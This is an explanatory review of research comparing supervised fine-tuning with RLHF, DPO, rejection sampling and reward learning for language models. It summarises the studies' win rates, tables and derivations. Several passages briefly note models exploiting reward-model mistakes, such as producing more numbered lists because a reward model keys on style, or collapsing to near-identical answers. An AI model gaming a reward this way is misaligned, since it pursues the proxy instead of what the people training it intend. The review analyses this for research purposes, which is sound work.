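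A language model can do this because its implied scores depend on how much an answer's probability has changed, and a tiny probability can grow many times over and still be tiny. Suppose correct answers start with a combined probability of one in a trillion. With $\beta = 1$, a model can score every correct answer 5 points above every incorrect one while raising that probability only to about one in 7 billion.

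Razin and colleagues argue that implied scores are less accurate because they depend too much on exact wording. In one experiment, they trained models to prefer answers that agreed with a statement to answers that disagreed with it. Both kinds of scorer were perfect on the original answers. When the researchers paraphrased the answers, the separate reward models were still perfect, but the implied scores were right only about 2% of the time. In a more realistic experiment with six models and a public set of chat comparisons, the differences were smaller and didn't all point the same way:

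| Test comparisons | Separate reward model | Implied scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same kind as in training | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |

Sensitivity to wording could also explain the ROUGE-L result, because ROUGE-L rewards exact words and a scorer that focuses on wording would lose little by doing so.

Razin and colleagues refute only the idea that a language model can't learn to judge answers well without learning to write them well. Their Hamiltonian model, for example, learned to judge answers well but got no better at writing them. They accept that the gap between generating and verifying may still explain why RLHF produces models that write better than those trained with DPO.

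### Other comparisons of online training with DPO

The most recent controlled comparison supports the view that the reward model matters more than the new answers. In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) trained two Pythia models on dialogue data from Anthropic and found that three rounds of online DPO consistently beat offline DPO. They then tried an offline method in which a separate preference model replaces each human verdict with a probability, such as a 70% chance that the first answer is better. The language model learns from these probabilities on the original comparisons, without writing any new answers. This method did about as well as online DPO on chat benchmarks and took about 42% less training time.

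This method did about as well as online training, which suggests that the benefit of online training doesn't come mainly from practice on the model's own answers. Zhang and colleagues still think such practice is probably part of the explanation. In their Pythia experiments, the same reward model supplied the preferences and scored the results, so the size of the gap there may not reflect what people would prefer.

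In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) found that online reinforcement learning beat SFT in some conditions but not in others. Li trained Qwen models on school-level maths problems with known answers, so the study tested online reinforcement learning but not human preferences. At 1.5 billion parameters, models trained with the best online method solved 58.0% of test problems, compared with 54.4% for SFT and 49.1% for DPO. At 0.5 billion, the same method reached 32.5%, slightly behind SFT and DPO at 34.0% each. On harder, competition-level problems, five methods, including SFT and online training, scored within 0.54 points of each other.

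Li suspects that some of the larger differences came from how well the models followed the required answer format. Two other online methods did worse than DPO at 1.5 billion parameters, and one of them failed almost completely. Li did not run online training on the larger models. Among those, SFT did better than DPO at 3 billion parameters and worse at 7 billion.

Shi and colleagues offer a reason for such mixed results. They assume unlimited comparisons and ask whether each model is flexible enough for its job:

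| | Reward model can represent people's preferences | Reward model can't |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Language model can represent the ideal writer** | RLHF and DPO tie | DPO is at least as good |
| **Language model can't** | RLHF is at least as good | Either can win |

The researchers tested these cases with GPT-2 Large, an old model with 774 million parameters, and an online form of DPO. RLHF did better than DPO when they gave it the true reward but froze half of the language model's layers. DPO did better when they weakened only the reward model.

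The reward model also has an advantage when comparisons are limited and people's preferences depend on only a few features. In a simplified two-token task with $n$ comparisons, where only $k$ of $d$ possible features affect preferences, the error of a well-designed reward model shrinks roughly in proportion to $k \log d / n$, while DPO's error shrinks only in proportion to $d/n$. With 1,000 features of which 10 matter, DPO's error would be about 14 times as large, ignoring constants.

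Older studies fit this pattern fairly well. Shi and colleagues note that Xu and colleagues (2024) found RLHF better than DPO when the reward was perfect, while the original DPO paper, which probably used a weak reward model, found DPO better. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites Ivison and colleagues (2024), who found that switching from DPO to PPO improved results by 2.5%, while better comparison data improved them by 8%.

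Online training therefore seems to have an advantage, but only under some conditions. The advantage was large for summaries and small or absent in several other settings, and it depends heavily on the reward model. All the controlled experiments described here used models of at most 8 billion parameters, so they provide little evidence of how large the gap is in today's largest models.

### Where judging is as hard as writing

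Some answers are hardly easier for people to judge than to write. A labeler has to read a long novel to compare two summaries of it. A labeler choosing between two medical answers that disagree about a drug's side effects may need to do the same research as someone writing the answer. A comparison then takes nearly as much time as a demonstration and provides much less information, so an expert's time may be better spent writing. A labeler who skips the research might also choose the answer that merely sounds better.

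How much easier it is to judge an answer than to write one depends on the judge as well as the task. Someone who knows a family can easily tell which of two wedding toasts suits the bride, but a reward model with no information about her can't judge this reliably. On the other hand, a program can quickly check a thousand-line calculation that would take a person all day to check.

Swamy and colleagues expect online training to have a larger advantage on tasks that require more planning, such as long conversations or work by AI agents. These tasks involve many more decisions, but the result is still simple to check. However, their experiments covered only Reddit summaries of about 50 tokens.

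## Supervised training on selected or expert text

Swamy and colleagues got their strong results on Reddit summaries by training online with DPO rather than reinforcement learning. Perhaps much of RLHF's advantage comes from selecting good answers, and the reinforcement learning algorithm matters less. One way to test this is to select answers with a reward model and train on them with ordinary SFT.

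### Training on a model's own best answers

This method is called rejection-sampling fine-tuning:

1. The current model writes several answers to each prompt.
2. A reward model scores them.
3. The developer keeps the best answer to each prompt and discards the rest.
4. SFT trains the model on the answers that remain.
5. The new model writes new answers, and the cycle starts again.

Step 4 uses the same loss as SFT on human demonstrations. People's preferences still shape the result, because the reward model that selects the answers was trained on their comparisons. People can also select the answers themselves, as OpenAI's labelers did for text-davinci-002. On maths problems, a simple rule is enough. The method in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) keeps the sampled solutions that reach the correct answer.

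Repeated selection can take a model well past its starting point, even though each round is pure imitation, because the answers it imitates keep getting better. In the normal-distribution example, suppose a perfect judge keeps the best of four answers and the model learns to match their quality exactly. Mean quality rises from 0 to 1.03. The best of four answers from this new model is as good as the best of 16 from the original. A third round matches the best of 64, with a mean of about 2.3. Real judges make mistakes and real models learn imperfectly, so the actual gains would be smaller.

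Rejection sampling discards information. In the earlier example of four answers that scored 2, 1, 0 and −3, the policy-gradient update pushed hardest against the worst one. Rejection sampling trains only on the answer that scored 2, so it doesn't distinguish the answer that scored 1 from the one that scored −3. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) points out that training without negative examples keeps a model closer to its data, which limits how much it can improve before it has to generate new answers.

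Developers have mostly combined rejection sampling with other methods. Touvron and colleagues used it alone for the first four RLHF versions of Llama 2-Chat, then followed it with PPO for the fifth. They sampled only from their largest model and trained the smaller ones on its best answers. A version trained only on its predecessor's answers got worse at some tasks, such as writing rhyming verse. Adding the best answers from all earlier versions helped.

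Meta replaced PPO with DPO for Llama 3 in 2024. In each of six rounds, a reward model picked the best of 10 to 30 answers to a prompt, and Meta trained Llama 3 on the selected answers with SFT, then on comparisons with DPO. Zeng and colleagues explain that a version of DeepSeek-R1 trained purely on verifiable rewards wrote poorly and mixed languages. For the final R1, DeepSeek sampled solutions from a model trained by reinforcement learning, kept the correct and readable ones for a new round of SFT, and then ran reinforcement learning again.

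### SuperHF against RLHF

These recipes change too many things at once to show what selection alone contributes. Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues (2023) tested this more directly in *SuperHF*, using models with 7 billion parameters. They suspected that the reward model was the crucial part of RLHF and that PPO might be unnecessary.

In their method, the model writes 16 answers to a prompt, a reward model picks the best, and the model takes one training step on it before moving on to the next prompt. The loss also has a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

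$$L(\theta) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{selected}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta) + \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta).$$

The first term is ordinary SFT on the selected answers, and the second is a penalty. Without the penalty, the model earned the highest rewards but gave nearly the same answer to everything. With a large enough penalty, it lost a little reward and its answers stayed almost as varied as the starting model's.

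| Measure | RLHF with PPO | SuperHF |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Runs that raised the reward, across many settings | 15.0% | 85.4% |
| Average score from a second reward model (untrained LLaMA: −2.73) | −2.11 | −1.58 |
| Calibration error (starting model: 0.0081) | 0.0102 | 0.0050 |
| Win rate against the other method, judged by GPT-4 | 55% | 45% |
| Training time | 1 | about 6 |

Calibration error measures the gap between a model's confidence in its multiple-choice answers and how often those answers are right. The win rates are very weak evidence because GPT-4 judged only 640 pairs of answers from eight models, or about 23 for each pair of models. SuperHF had the highest overall rating, even though it narrowly lost to RLHF head to head.

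SuperHF's advantage in stability came mostly from its easier setup. Once Mukobi and colleagues had found good settings for each method, the results varied about equally from run to run. Finding those settings for PPO took months and hundreds of runs, and even then PPO did not significantly raise the reward when it started from the base model. The study shows that selection plus SFT can match or beat a PPO setup that the researchers struggled to tune, but a team with more PPO experience might have got a different result.

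The average scores do not show how bad the worst answers were. The lowest score was −11.69 for untrained LLaMA, −11.19 after RLHF and −11.75 after SuperHF. A single answer from each model is weak evidence about the lower tail, but neither method had eliminated terrible answers, at least by the reward model's standard.

Keeping the better of two answers is a much weaker filter than keeping the best of 16. Mukobi and colleagues also tried SFT on the preferred answers from a set of human comparisons, and one such model did worse than the others on many tests. They thought most of the preferred answers were quite bad, just less bad than the alternatives. A reward model can still learn from such pairs what makes one answer better than another, but SFT trains the model to write the less bad answer.

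Reinforcement learning may add more on reasoning tasks. *Agent Q* (2024), a paper on training AI agents, reports that fine-tuning on filtered answers tends to do worse than standard reinforcement learning, particularly in reasoning. For ordinary chat, the evidence suggests that selecting answers with a reward model can provide much of RLHF's benefit, but nobody has measured the share precisely.

### A floor under the reinforcement learning objective

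*Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning* (Qin and Springenberg, 2025) builds on older results to show that SFT on filtered data maximizes a lower bound on the reinforcement learning objective. This gives a mathematical reason why selection works.

Suppose the reward $R$ is 1 for an acceptable answer and 0 for any other. Reinforcement learning then tries to maximize the share of acceptable answers, $J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[R(x,y)]$. If the developer has only answers from some other source $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, which may be a person or a model, the same quantity can be written as an average over those:

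$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\,R(x,y)\right].$$

Any positive number $u$ satisfies $u \ge 1 + \log u$. Applying this to the ratio gives

$$J(\theta) \ge \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[R(x,y)\,\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big] + C,$$

where $C$ doesn't depend on the model being trained. Since $R$ is 0 for every rejected answer, only the accepted ones count, and raising their log-probability is exactly what SFT does. Each improvement on the filtered data therefore raises a floor under the reinforcement learning objective.

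The floor can be far below the true value of $J$. Suppose there is one acceptable answer and the source gives it a quarter of the time. Before training, a model identical to the source has a $J$ of 0.25, and the floor is also 0.25. Once SFT teaches the model to give that answer every time, $J$ is 1 but the floor is only 0.60. Qin and Springenberg note that the bound gets looser as the model moves away from the source of its data.

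SFT on filtered data is still mass-covering, so it pushes the model to learn every accepted answer, even though any one of them would earn the full reward. A model too small to learn them all might waste capacity on the extra answers.

SFT on the selected answers would make a flexible enough model match the source's distribution with the rejected answers removed. The formula for the ideal RLHF model gives the same result when the reward is 0 or 1 and $\beta$ is close to zero. *RLHF in an SFT Way* extends the idea to graded rewards by turning RLHF's ideal solution into SFT that weights each answer according to its reward.

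Qin and Springenberg tighten the bound by giving more weight to accepted answers that have become more likely during training. On AIME 2024, a US maths competition, their model solved 66.7% of the problems, more than a model trained on the same examples with ordinary SFT. So part of the gap between SFT and reinforcement learning may come from how SFT weights its data, and a developer can reduce it while still using supervised training.

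### Choosing the demonstrators

A developer can also select the people or documents that supply the demonstrations. The best-known example is LIMA, a 65-billion-parameter model. Zhou and colleagues at Meta and several universities fine-tuned it in 2023 on only 1,000 examples, without RLHF. They took 750 examples from sources such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, choosing for quality and variety, and wrote the other 250 themselves in a consistent style.

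People then compared LIMA's answers to 300 new prompts with those of other systems. They judged LIMA's answer as good or better in 43% of cases against GPT-4, 58% against Google's Bard, and 65% against OpenAI's DaVinci003. OpenAI had trained DaVinci003 with human feedback, so a thousand good demonstrations were enough to compete with an RLHF model of that period. But these figures include ties, and people preferred GPT-4's answer to LIMA's 57% of the time. The systems also started from different pretrained models, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of SFT or RLHF.

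Choosing by hand works for 1,000 examples but not for a million. Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, estimate each annotator's expertise automatically during SFT. Their method needs to know only who supplied each label. It assumes that annotator $i$, with expertise $e_i$ between 0 and 1, gives label $y$ with probability

$$P(y \mid x, i) = e_i\,\pi_\theta(y\mid x) + \frac{1-e_i}{K},$$

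where $K$ is the number of possible labels. An annotator with $e_i = 1$ answers as the model would, and one with $e_i = 0$ guesses at random. Training adjusts the model and all the expertise values together to make the observed labels as likely as possible.

Suppose the model gives a label a probability of 0.2 on a yes-or-no question, and an annotator chooses that label. If the annotator's expertise is 0.9, the example changes the model 78% as much as it would in ordinary SFT. If it is 0.1, the example changes the model only 4% as much. Annotators who often disagree with what the model has learned from everyone else lose influence.

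Ghiasvand and colleagues tested this on small Flan-T5 models, with real labels from crowd workers. On three datasets, they used only the most and least reliable workers to widen the variation in reliability. Their method did best in all 12 setups on these datasets, beating the strongest alternative by 2.9 percentage points on average. With simulated errors on multiple-choice questions, it beat ordinary SFT in 152 of 162 setups, by 5.0 points on average.

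This is good evidence that SFT doesn't have to weight every annotator equally. However, the method works only for tasks with a fixed set of labels, such as toxicity classification, because it relies on agreement between annotators. Agreement is harder to measure in open-ended writing, where two good wedding toasts may have hardly a word in common. The method could also fail if most annotators share a misconception, because the few who know better would look unreliable.

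### Novelists as demonstrators

In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) tested a much more ambitious choice of demonstrators. They asked people and AI models to write passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 acclaimed authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood. Both groups received the same detailed instructions about content. The human writers had Master of Fine Arts degrees from leading creative writing programs.

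The researchers generated some of the AI passages by giving three chatbots from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) the instructions and some examples. They generated the rest with 30 versions of ChatGPT, each fine-tuned on the complete works of a different author.

Next, 516 college-educated readers recruited online and 28 MFA-trained writers compared AI passages with human ones, without knowing which was which. The MFA-trained writers had also written the human passages but never judged their own. Together, the two groups made 10,920 judgments about which passage was closer to the author's style and which was better written.

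Chakrabarty and colleagues report odds ratios, where values above 1 favor AI. Their ratio divides the odds of choosing the AI passage by the odds of choosing the human one, which makes preferences look stronger than they do as win rates. For example, a ratio of 8.16 corresponds to a win rate of 74%. The table gives both, with the win rates for prompted chatbots worked out from the ratios:

| Readers and question | Prompted chatbots | Fine-tuned ChatGPT |
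| --- | --- | --- |
| MFA-trained, style | 0.16 (about 29%) | 8.16 (74%) |
| MFA-trained, quality | 0.13 (about 27%) | 1.87 (58%) |
| General, style | 1.06 (about 51%) | 16.65 (80%) |
| General, quality | 1.82 (about 57%) | 5.42 (70%) |

The MFA-trained writers chose the chatbot's passage about a quarter of the time, but they chose the fine-tuned model's more than half the time. General readers already preferred the chatbots' passages to the MFA-trained writers', and fine-tuning increased that preference. However, general readers hardly agreed with one another about quality. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.08 when comparing the chatbots' passages and 0.12 when comparing the fine-tuned models', while the MFA-trained writers scored 0.41 and 0.67.

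The fine-tuned model won more than half of its quality comparisons for 28 of the 30 authors, and its lead was statistically significant for 21. Models fine-tuned on authors who had written more were not better. Fine-tuning and generating text cost a median of $81 per author.

Fine-tuning also seems to have removed the chatbot's usual voice. Pangram, a program that detects AI writing, flagged 97% of the prompted passages but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. MFA-trained readers liked prompted passages much less when the detection scores were higher, partly because those passages contained more clichés. After fine-tuning, clichés no longer explained a significant part of readers' choices.

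These results suggest that imitation does not limit a model to the quality of the average human writer. MFA graduates write much better than most people, and other MFA graduates preferred the fine-tuned model's prose to theirs. Before it was fine-tuned to imitate expert text, the model wrote much worse than the MFA graduates, even though its earlier training had included RLHF. If an SFT model writes like an average annotator, it may be because average annotators wrote its demonstrations.

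These results don't contradict the stricter cap in the Llama 2 paper, because the most skilled demonstrators here were the authors themselves, and no reader compared the model's passages with Atwood's own. The human writers also had to imitate someone else's style, which gives an obvious advantage to a model trained on everything the author published. Expert readers favored the model by a smaller margin on quality, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 52% to 63% for its win rate.

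The study also does not show what SFT could do alone, because ChatGPT had already gone through RLHF, which may have helped it follow the detailed instructions. A version fine-tuned from a base model would have helped separate the two effects. Also, 450 words is too short to test plot or consistency, which a novelist has to sustain for hundreds of pages.

### Learning a reward from demonstrations

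Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from demonstrations instead of copying them. Zeng and colleagues describe a version that needs no human comparisons. The model answers each prompt in the demonstration data, and each answer is paired with the demonstration for that prompt. A reward model trains on these pairs with its usual loss, always treating the demonstration as the preferred answer. Reinforcement learning then trains the model to earn higher scores. The improved model writes new answers, and the reward model learns to distinguish them from the demonstrations.

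Zeng and colleagues compared this with SFT on UltraChat, a large set of conversations written by a model. They began with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model that already had SFT on UltraChat. They also tried SPIN, which treats demonstrations as winners too but trains the language model directly, much as DPO does. The scores are from MT-Bench, a test of 80 two-turn conversations graded out of 10:

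| Model | First turn | Second turn | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SFT | 5.66 | 5.09 | 5.37 |
| SPIN, one round | 6.75 | 5.56 | 6.16 |
| SPIN, two rounds | 3.18 | 3.41 | 3.29 |
| Learned reward, one round | 6.71 | 5.96 | 6.33 |
| Learned reward, two rounds | 7.01 | 6.19 | 6.60 |

The same demonstrations could be used to train a much better model than SFT produced, which fits the idea that SFT uses them inefficiently. The separate reward model also seems to have made training more stable, since SPIN's training broke down in its second round. But every alternative included extra training after SFT, and Zeng and colleagues don't report what more SFT would have achieved. They tested one model on 80 questions, so small differences in the table may be noise.

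A reward model trained this way can learn to recognize who wrote an answer instead of how good it is. If the demonstrator uses numbered lists more often than the model does, the reward model can tell their answers apart by the lists alone, and reinforcement learning will then produce more lists. To avoid this, Sun and van der Schaar (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations for LLM Alignment*, suggest running SFT on the demonstrations first, then training the reward model to prefer the SFT model's answers to those from before SFT. Both sets of answers come from versions of the same model, so they differ less in incidental features. The reward model learns what SFT improved and can be used to extend those improvements.

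With demonstrations by GPT-4, they used this reward for best-of-n sampling from the SFT model. On requests for help, the selected answers beat the SFT model's in 93% of comparisons and lost in 3%. On prompts that tested harmlessness, they won 68% and lost 18%. A reward model trained on human comparisons did slightly better on helpfulness and worse on harmlessness. The reward from demonstrations thus produced large gains over SFT without any human comparisons, but GPT-4 was also the judge, so answers may have scored higher for resembling GPT-4's own.

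Sun and van der Schaar expected the worst results from training a reward model to distinguish demonstrations from the SFT model's answers, but Zeng and colleagues' model improved with this method. This may be because they retrained the reward model each round, which gives the language model less time to exploit any one of the reward model's mistakes.

Developers can also train a single reward model on both demonstrations and comparisons. In *Joint Demonstration and Preference Learning Improves Policy Alignment with Human Feedback*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024) argue that standard RLHF wastes demonstrations by not using them to train the reward model. If two answers are equally good but a careless labeler prefers one, the reward model may learn a difference that doesn't exist, and demonstrations that include both answers could correct it. In their test, adding UltraChat demonstrations to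 a set of comparisons raised the reward model's average accuracy from 71.2% to 72.6%. Most of the gain was on reasoning questions, where accuracy rose from 69.2% to 76.8%, while accuracy on difficult chat questions fell by about a point.

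## Human evaluations of the two methods

Between 2020 and 2023, several teams had people judge the answers of SFT and RLHF models. Those models are long out of date, but the results give an idea of how much RLHF improved answers in people's judgment.

### The gap between SFT and RLHF

In the summarization study, Stiennon and colleagues found that people preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter RLHF model to the Reddit posters' own summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for an SFT model ten times its size. On a scale of 1 to 7, labelers gave the top mark to 45% of the summaries from a 6.7-billion-parameter RLHF model, compared with 20% for the SFT model of the same size. The RLHF model did better on accuracy, coherence and especially coverage, or how much of the post's important information the summary includes.

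One post was from a man going to the beach on a date. The SFT model's summary mentioned a girl he had met a few days earlier and included his questions about what to bring and what to do. The RLHF model's summary included a similar request for advice, but also mentioned that this was his first ever date, that they were cycling there and that he was nervous.

All the models used greedy decoding, and the gap would probably have been larger at a higher temperature.

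In the most quoted result in this literature, Ouyang and colleagues found that labelers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. But the comparison measures the effect of the whole training process, including SFT, and GPT-3 is a weak baseline because it often continues a prompt instead of answering it. When the researchers added well-chosen examples to GPT-3's prompt, InstructGPT's win rate fell to 71%.

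Labelers preferred InstructGPT to the SFT model of the same size 73% of the time, which is the relevant figure for comparing the two methods. That is odds of less than 3 to 1, whereas 85% is odds of nearly 6 to 1. The test prompts came from customers whose data OpenAI had not used in training. The separate group of labelers who had supplied no training data had similar preferences.

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) found a smaller gap on a harder task. They trained GPT-3 to answer questions from Reddit's "Explain Like I'm Five" forum by searching the web in a text-only browser and writing a paragraph with references. The SFT model learned from about 6,000 demonstrations by people using the same browser. People preferred the 175-billion-parameter RLHF model to the SFT model of the same size 58% of the time. Best-of-64 sampling from the SFT model, using the same kind of reward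 model, won 68% of its comparisons with the plain SFT model.

Nakano and colleagues suggest several reasons for the difference. The web is unpredictable, so it helps to try many searches and judge the results afterwards. The reward model was also trained mostly on answers from SFT and best-of-n models, which may have made its mistakes easier for reinforcement learning to exploit. Reinforcement learning, unlike best-of-n, also needs careful tuning. Combining the two was hardly better than best-of-n alone.

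Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, ran the best-controlled comparison of this period. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 10,000 examples from the Alpaca dataset, then had crowd workers compare pairs of its answers to another 10,000 instructions. Several methods then started from the same SFT model and used the same comparisons. To evaluate the results, crowd workers compared each model's answers to 805 instructions with those of OpenAI's text-davinci-003:

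| Method | Win rate over text-davinci-003 |
| --- | --- |
| LLaMA without fine-tuning | 6.5% |
| SFT on 10,000 demonstrations | 44.3% |
| SFT on 52,000 demonstrations | 40.7% |
| SFT, then more SFT on the preferred answer from each comparison | 37.9% |
| SFT, then more SFT on best-of-n answers | 45.7% |
| SFT with best-of-1024 sampling | 50.7% |
| SFT, then RLHF with PPO | 55.1% |

The standard errors for the fine-tuned models are just under 2 percentage points, so the 11-point difference between SFT and RLHF is very unlikely to be due to chance. Still, SFT accounts for 38 points of the 49-point difference between the base model and the RLHF model.

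Training on best-of-n answers captured little of the benefit of best-of-n sampling. Selection did better in Mukobi and colleagues' study, where selection plus SFT roughly matched PPO. But they struggled to tune PPO, so the two studies together suggest that reinforcement learning, when it works well, can provide some benefit beyond selection.

RLHF's advantage also depended on the source of the comparisons. When Dubois and colleagues replaced the human comparisons with deliberately noisy ones from language models, the RLHF model's win rate with human evaluators was 43%, no better than SFT. With more consistent comparisons from GPT-4, the win rate was 50%.

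These studies used different opponents, but the Bradley-Terry model can put them roughly on one scale. It converts each win rate into log-odds, which can be added and subtracted. If RLHF beats text-davinci-003 55.1% of the time and SFT beats it 44.3% of the time, RLHF should beat SFT about 61% of the time. The same calculation gives 67% for Stiennon and colleagues' small RLHF model against the much larger SFT model. The direct results were 58% for WebGPT and 73% for InstructGPT, so people chose the SFT model's answer at least a quarter of the time in every study.

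Estimates of this kind can be quite inaccurate. OpenAI also fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN, a public collection of language tasks, and the resulting model won only 30% of its comparisons with the SFT baseline. Given that result and InstructGPT's 73% win rate against the same baseline, InstructGPT would be expected to beat the FLAN model 87% of the time. In a direct comparison, it won 78%.

### Comparisons with human writers

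The RLHF summarizers beat the posters' own summaries, but those were a weak baseline. The posters were Reddit users summarizing their own posts, more than half of which were about relationships. They were unpaid and had no instructions on what a good summary should contain. Their readers could also see the full post, whereas the labelers judged how well a summary would inform someone who couldn't. Stiennon and colleagues kept only summaries of 24 to 48 tokens, partly because very short ones were usually poor. Labelers still gave only 23% of the remaining summaries the top mark.

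The SFT models were trained to imitate weak summaries, so their results can't show how well SFT would have worked with summaries by skilled, paid writers.

Summaries from news organizations were also a weak standard. On articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, labelers gave the sites' own highlights an average of 5.5 out of 7 and the first three sentences of the article 6.2. Much of the difference was due to length, but the opening sentences still scored slightly higher after the researchers adjusted for it.

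Stiennon and colleagues looked at 20 cases in which labelers strongly preferred an article's opening sentences to its highlights. In 13, the highlights left out a key point, often because the sites wrote them for people who had already seen the headline. In 10, the highlights included information that wasn't in the article. Labelers would therefore prefer an article's first three sentences to the output of a model that imitated these highlights perfectly.

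WebGPT's demonstrators set a higher standard, since they were contractors, mostly with university degrees, who had passed a paid trial and spent about 15 minutes on each demonstration. Judges preferred the best-of-64 model's answers to theirs 56% of the time, counting a tie as half a win. The model's answers and the demonstrators' were about equally accurate, so the model's advantage must have come from something else. The model also won 69% of comparisons with the most upvoted answers on Reddit. Nakano and colleagues give more weight to the comparison with demonstrators, because the model and the demonstrators had the same task and wrote in a similar style, while many questions on Reddit get only a few low-effort answers.

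"WebGPT: Browser-assisted question-answering with human feedback" concludes that human feedback was essential, because a model that only imitates demonstrations is unlikely to win more than 50% of comparisons against its demonstrators. It allows that an imitator might do so by being less noisy than the people it copies, which is how chess models have beaten the players they were trained to imitate.

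The WebGPT results also allow a rough estimate of how the SFT and RLHF models would do against the demonstrators, a comparison the paper did not make. Best-of-64 beat the demonstrators 56% of the time and the SFT model 68% of the time, so the SFT model should beat the demonstrators about 37% of the time, and the RLHF model about 45%. If so, WebGPT outperformed its demonstrators by choosing among many attempts, and would not have done so with reinforcement learning alone.

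The comparison was also uneven, because the model had 64 attempts at each question and the demonstrator had one. Comparing the model's answer with the best of several people's answers would have been fairer.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) compared Anthropic's models with hired writers, who composed what they considered nearly ideal conversations between a person and an assistant. Crowd workers then ranked the writers' replies alongside replies from two RLHF models. They preferred replies from the model trained to be both helpful and harmless over the writers' replies 56% of the time. For the model trained only to be helpful, the figure was 51%. These results didn't quite match how the two models ranked in Anthropic's other tests, so the researchers treated the writers' level as a range instead of a single score.

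The writers had also made up the users' questions, and the researchers thought many of them were too easy for the models. A skilled writer has little chance to stand out on an easy question. The comparison didn't include an SFT model, so it can't show whether RLHF was necessary to reach the writers' level.

None of these studies tests the stricter cap described in the Llama 2 paper, which is the writing skill of the best annotators. WebGPT's answers were preferred 56% of the time over those of its demonstrators as a group, but the best demonstrators may still have written better answers than the model.

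In AlpacaFarm, the model text-davinci-003 wrote the demonstrations in the Alpaca dataset and was also the opponent in the evaluation, so the SFT and RLHF models competed directly against their demonstrator. The SFT model won 44% of its comparisons and the RLHF model won 55%. This fits the claim that RLHF can surpass the demonstrator where imitation falls short. There was only one demonstrator, so the average and the best were the same. But if the judges were simply choosing longer answers, the result reflects people's preferences more than the models' skill.

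### Length

People often prefer longer answers, and RLHF models tend to write them. In the summarization study, the RLHF models used more of the 48 tokens they were allowed. To correct for this, Stiennon and colleagues fitted a formula that predicted people's choices from the two systems being compared and the difference in summary length, then used it to calculate each win rate at equal lengths. The larger RLHF model's win rate over the posters' summaries fell from about 70% to about 65%. Length explained about a third of its advantage over the SFT model of the same size.

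Some of that third may reflect real quality. A 45-token summary can include more of the post than a 30-token one, and RLHF improved coverage the most. An SFT model learns the typical length of its demonstrations, even if readers would prefer more detail.

Length is a bigger problem for AlpacaFarm. The SFT model's answers averaged 278 characters, compared with 570 for best-of-16 sampling and 637 for the RLHF model. (The paper gives the last figure in tokens, probably by mistake, since the limit was 300 tokens.) When asked for the five most common causes of stress, the SFT model listed them in one short sentence. The RLHF model wrote a numbered list that explained each one, which some readers would find more useful and others tedious.

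Dubois and colleagues found that both their crowd workers and their model judges preferred longer answers. The win rates in their table don't correct for length, so it's hard to know how much of the 11-point gain from RLHF would remain if the answers were equally long.

Results for ChatGPT suggest that answer length can have a large effect. When asked to keep its answers under 1,000 characters, ChatGPT won 53% of its human comparisons with text-davinci-003. A 7-billion-parameter RLHF model did slightly better by this measure. In a similar test with a model judge and no length limit, ChatGPT won 89% and the 7-billion-parameter model won 44%.

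### How carefully the researchers tuned SFT

An SFT model can look worse than it is if researchers put less work into tuning it. Nakano and colleagues used human evaluations and reward-model scores to tune their SFT model's number of training passes and sampling temperature, settling on a temperature of 0.8. This tuning alone closed much of the gap they had first seen between SFT and reinforcement learning.

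Temperature can affect the two methods differently. Stiennon and colleagues measured how closely the models' summaries matched the wording of the posters' own summaries. The SFT models scored slightly higher than the RLHF models with greedy decoding, but lower at higher temperatures. This makes sense if RLHF has already made unlikely, low-quality wording rarer. AlpacaFarm used a temperature of 0.7 for every model except in best-of-n sampling, where it used 1.0. A lower temperature might have helped the SFT model more than the RLHF model.

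InstructGPT's RLHF model started from a different SFT model than the one used as the baseline. The starting model was trained for two passes over the demonstrations instead of 16, with some pretraining text mixed in. Ouyang and colleagues also mixed pretraining text into the reinforcement learning stage, though this made little difference to labelers' preferences.

The 73% win rate therefore comes from comparing two models whose training differed in more than RLHF. It isn't obvious which way this biases the result. The researchers chose the baseline for its high reward-model score, so it was probably a stronger SFT model than the one RLHF started from. If so, the win rate may understate what RLHF added.

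Labelers were also instructed to prioritize helpfulness when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. The RLHF model therefore won under a somewhat different standard from the one it was trained on. Ouyang and colleagues specify greedy decoding for their automatic benchmarks, but they may or may not have used it for the human comparisons.

### Spending the effort on demonstrations instead

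Stiennon and colleagues collected about 65,000 comparisons, which took thousands of hours. They acknowledge that a fair test would require spending the same time collecting high-quality demonstrations and then training an SFT model on them. They didn't run this test because it would have been too expensive.

In WebGPT, a comparison took about 10 minutes, not much less than a demonstration, because judges had to check each claim against the references. The roughly 16,000 comparisons used to train the reward models therefore took about 2,700 hours. As a rough estimate, people could have produced 10,700 more demonstrations in that time, for a total of almost 17,000 instead of 6,200.

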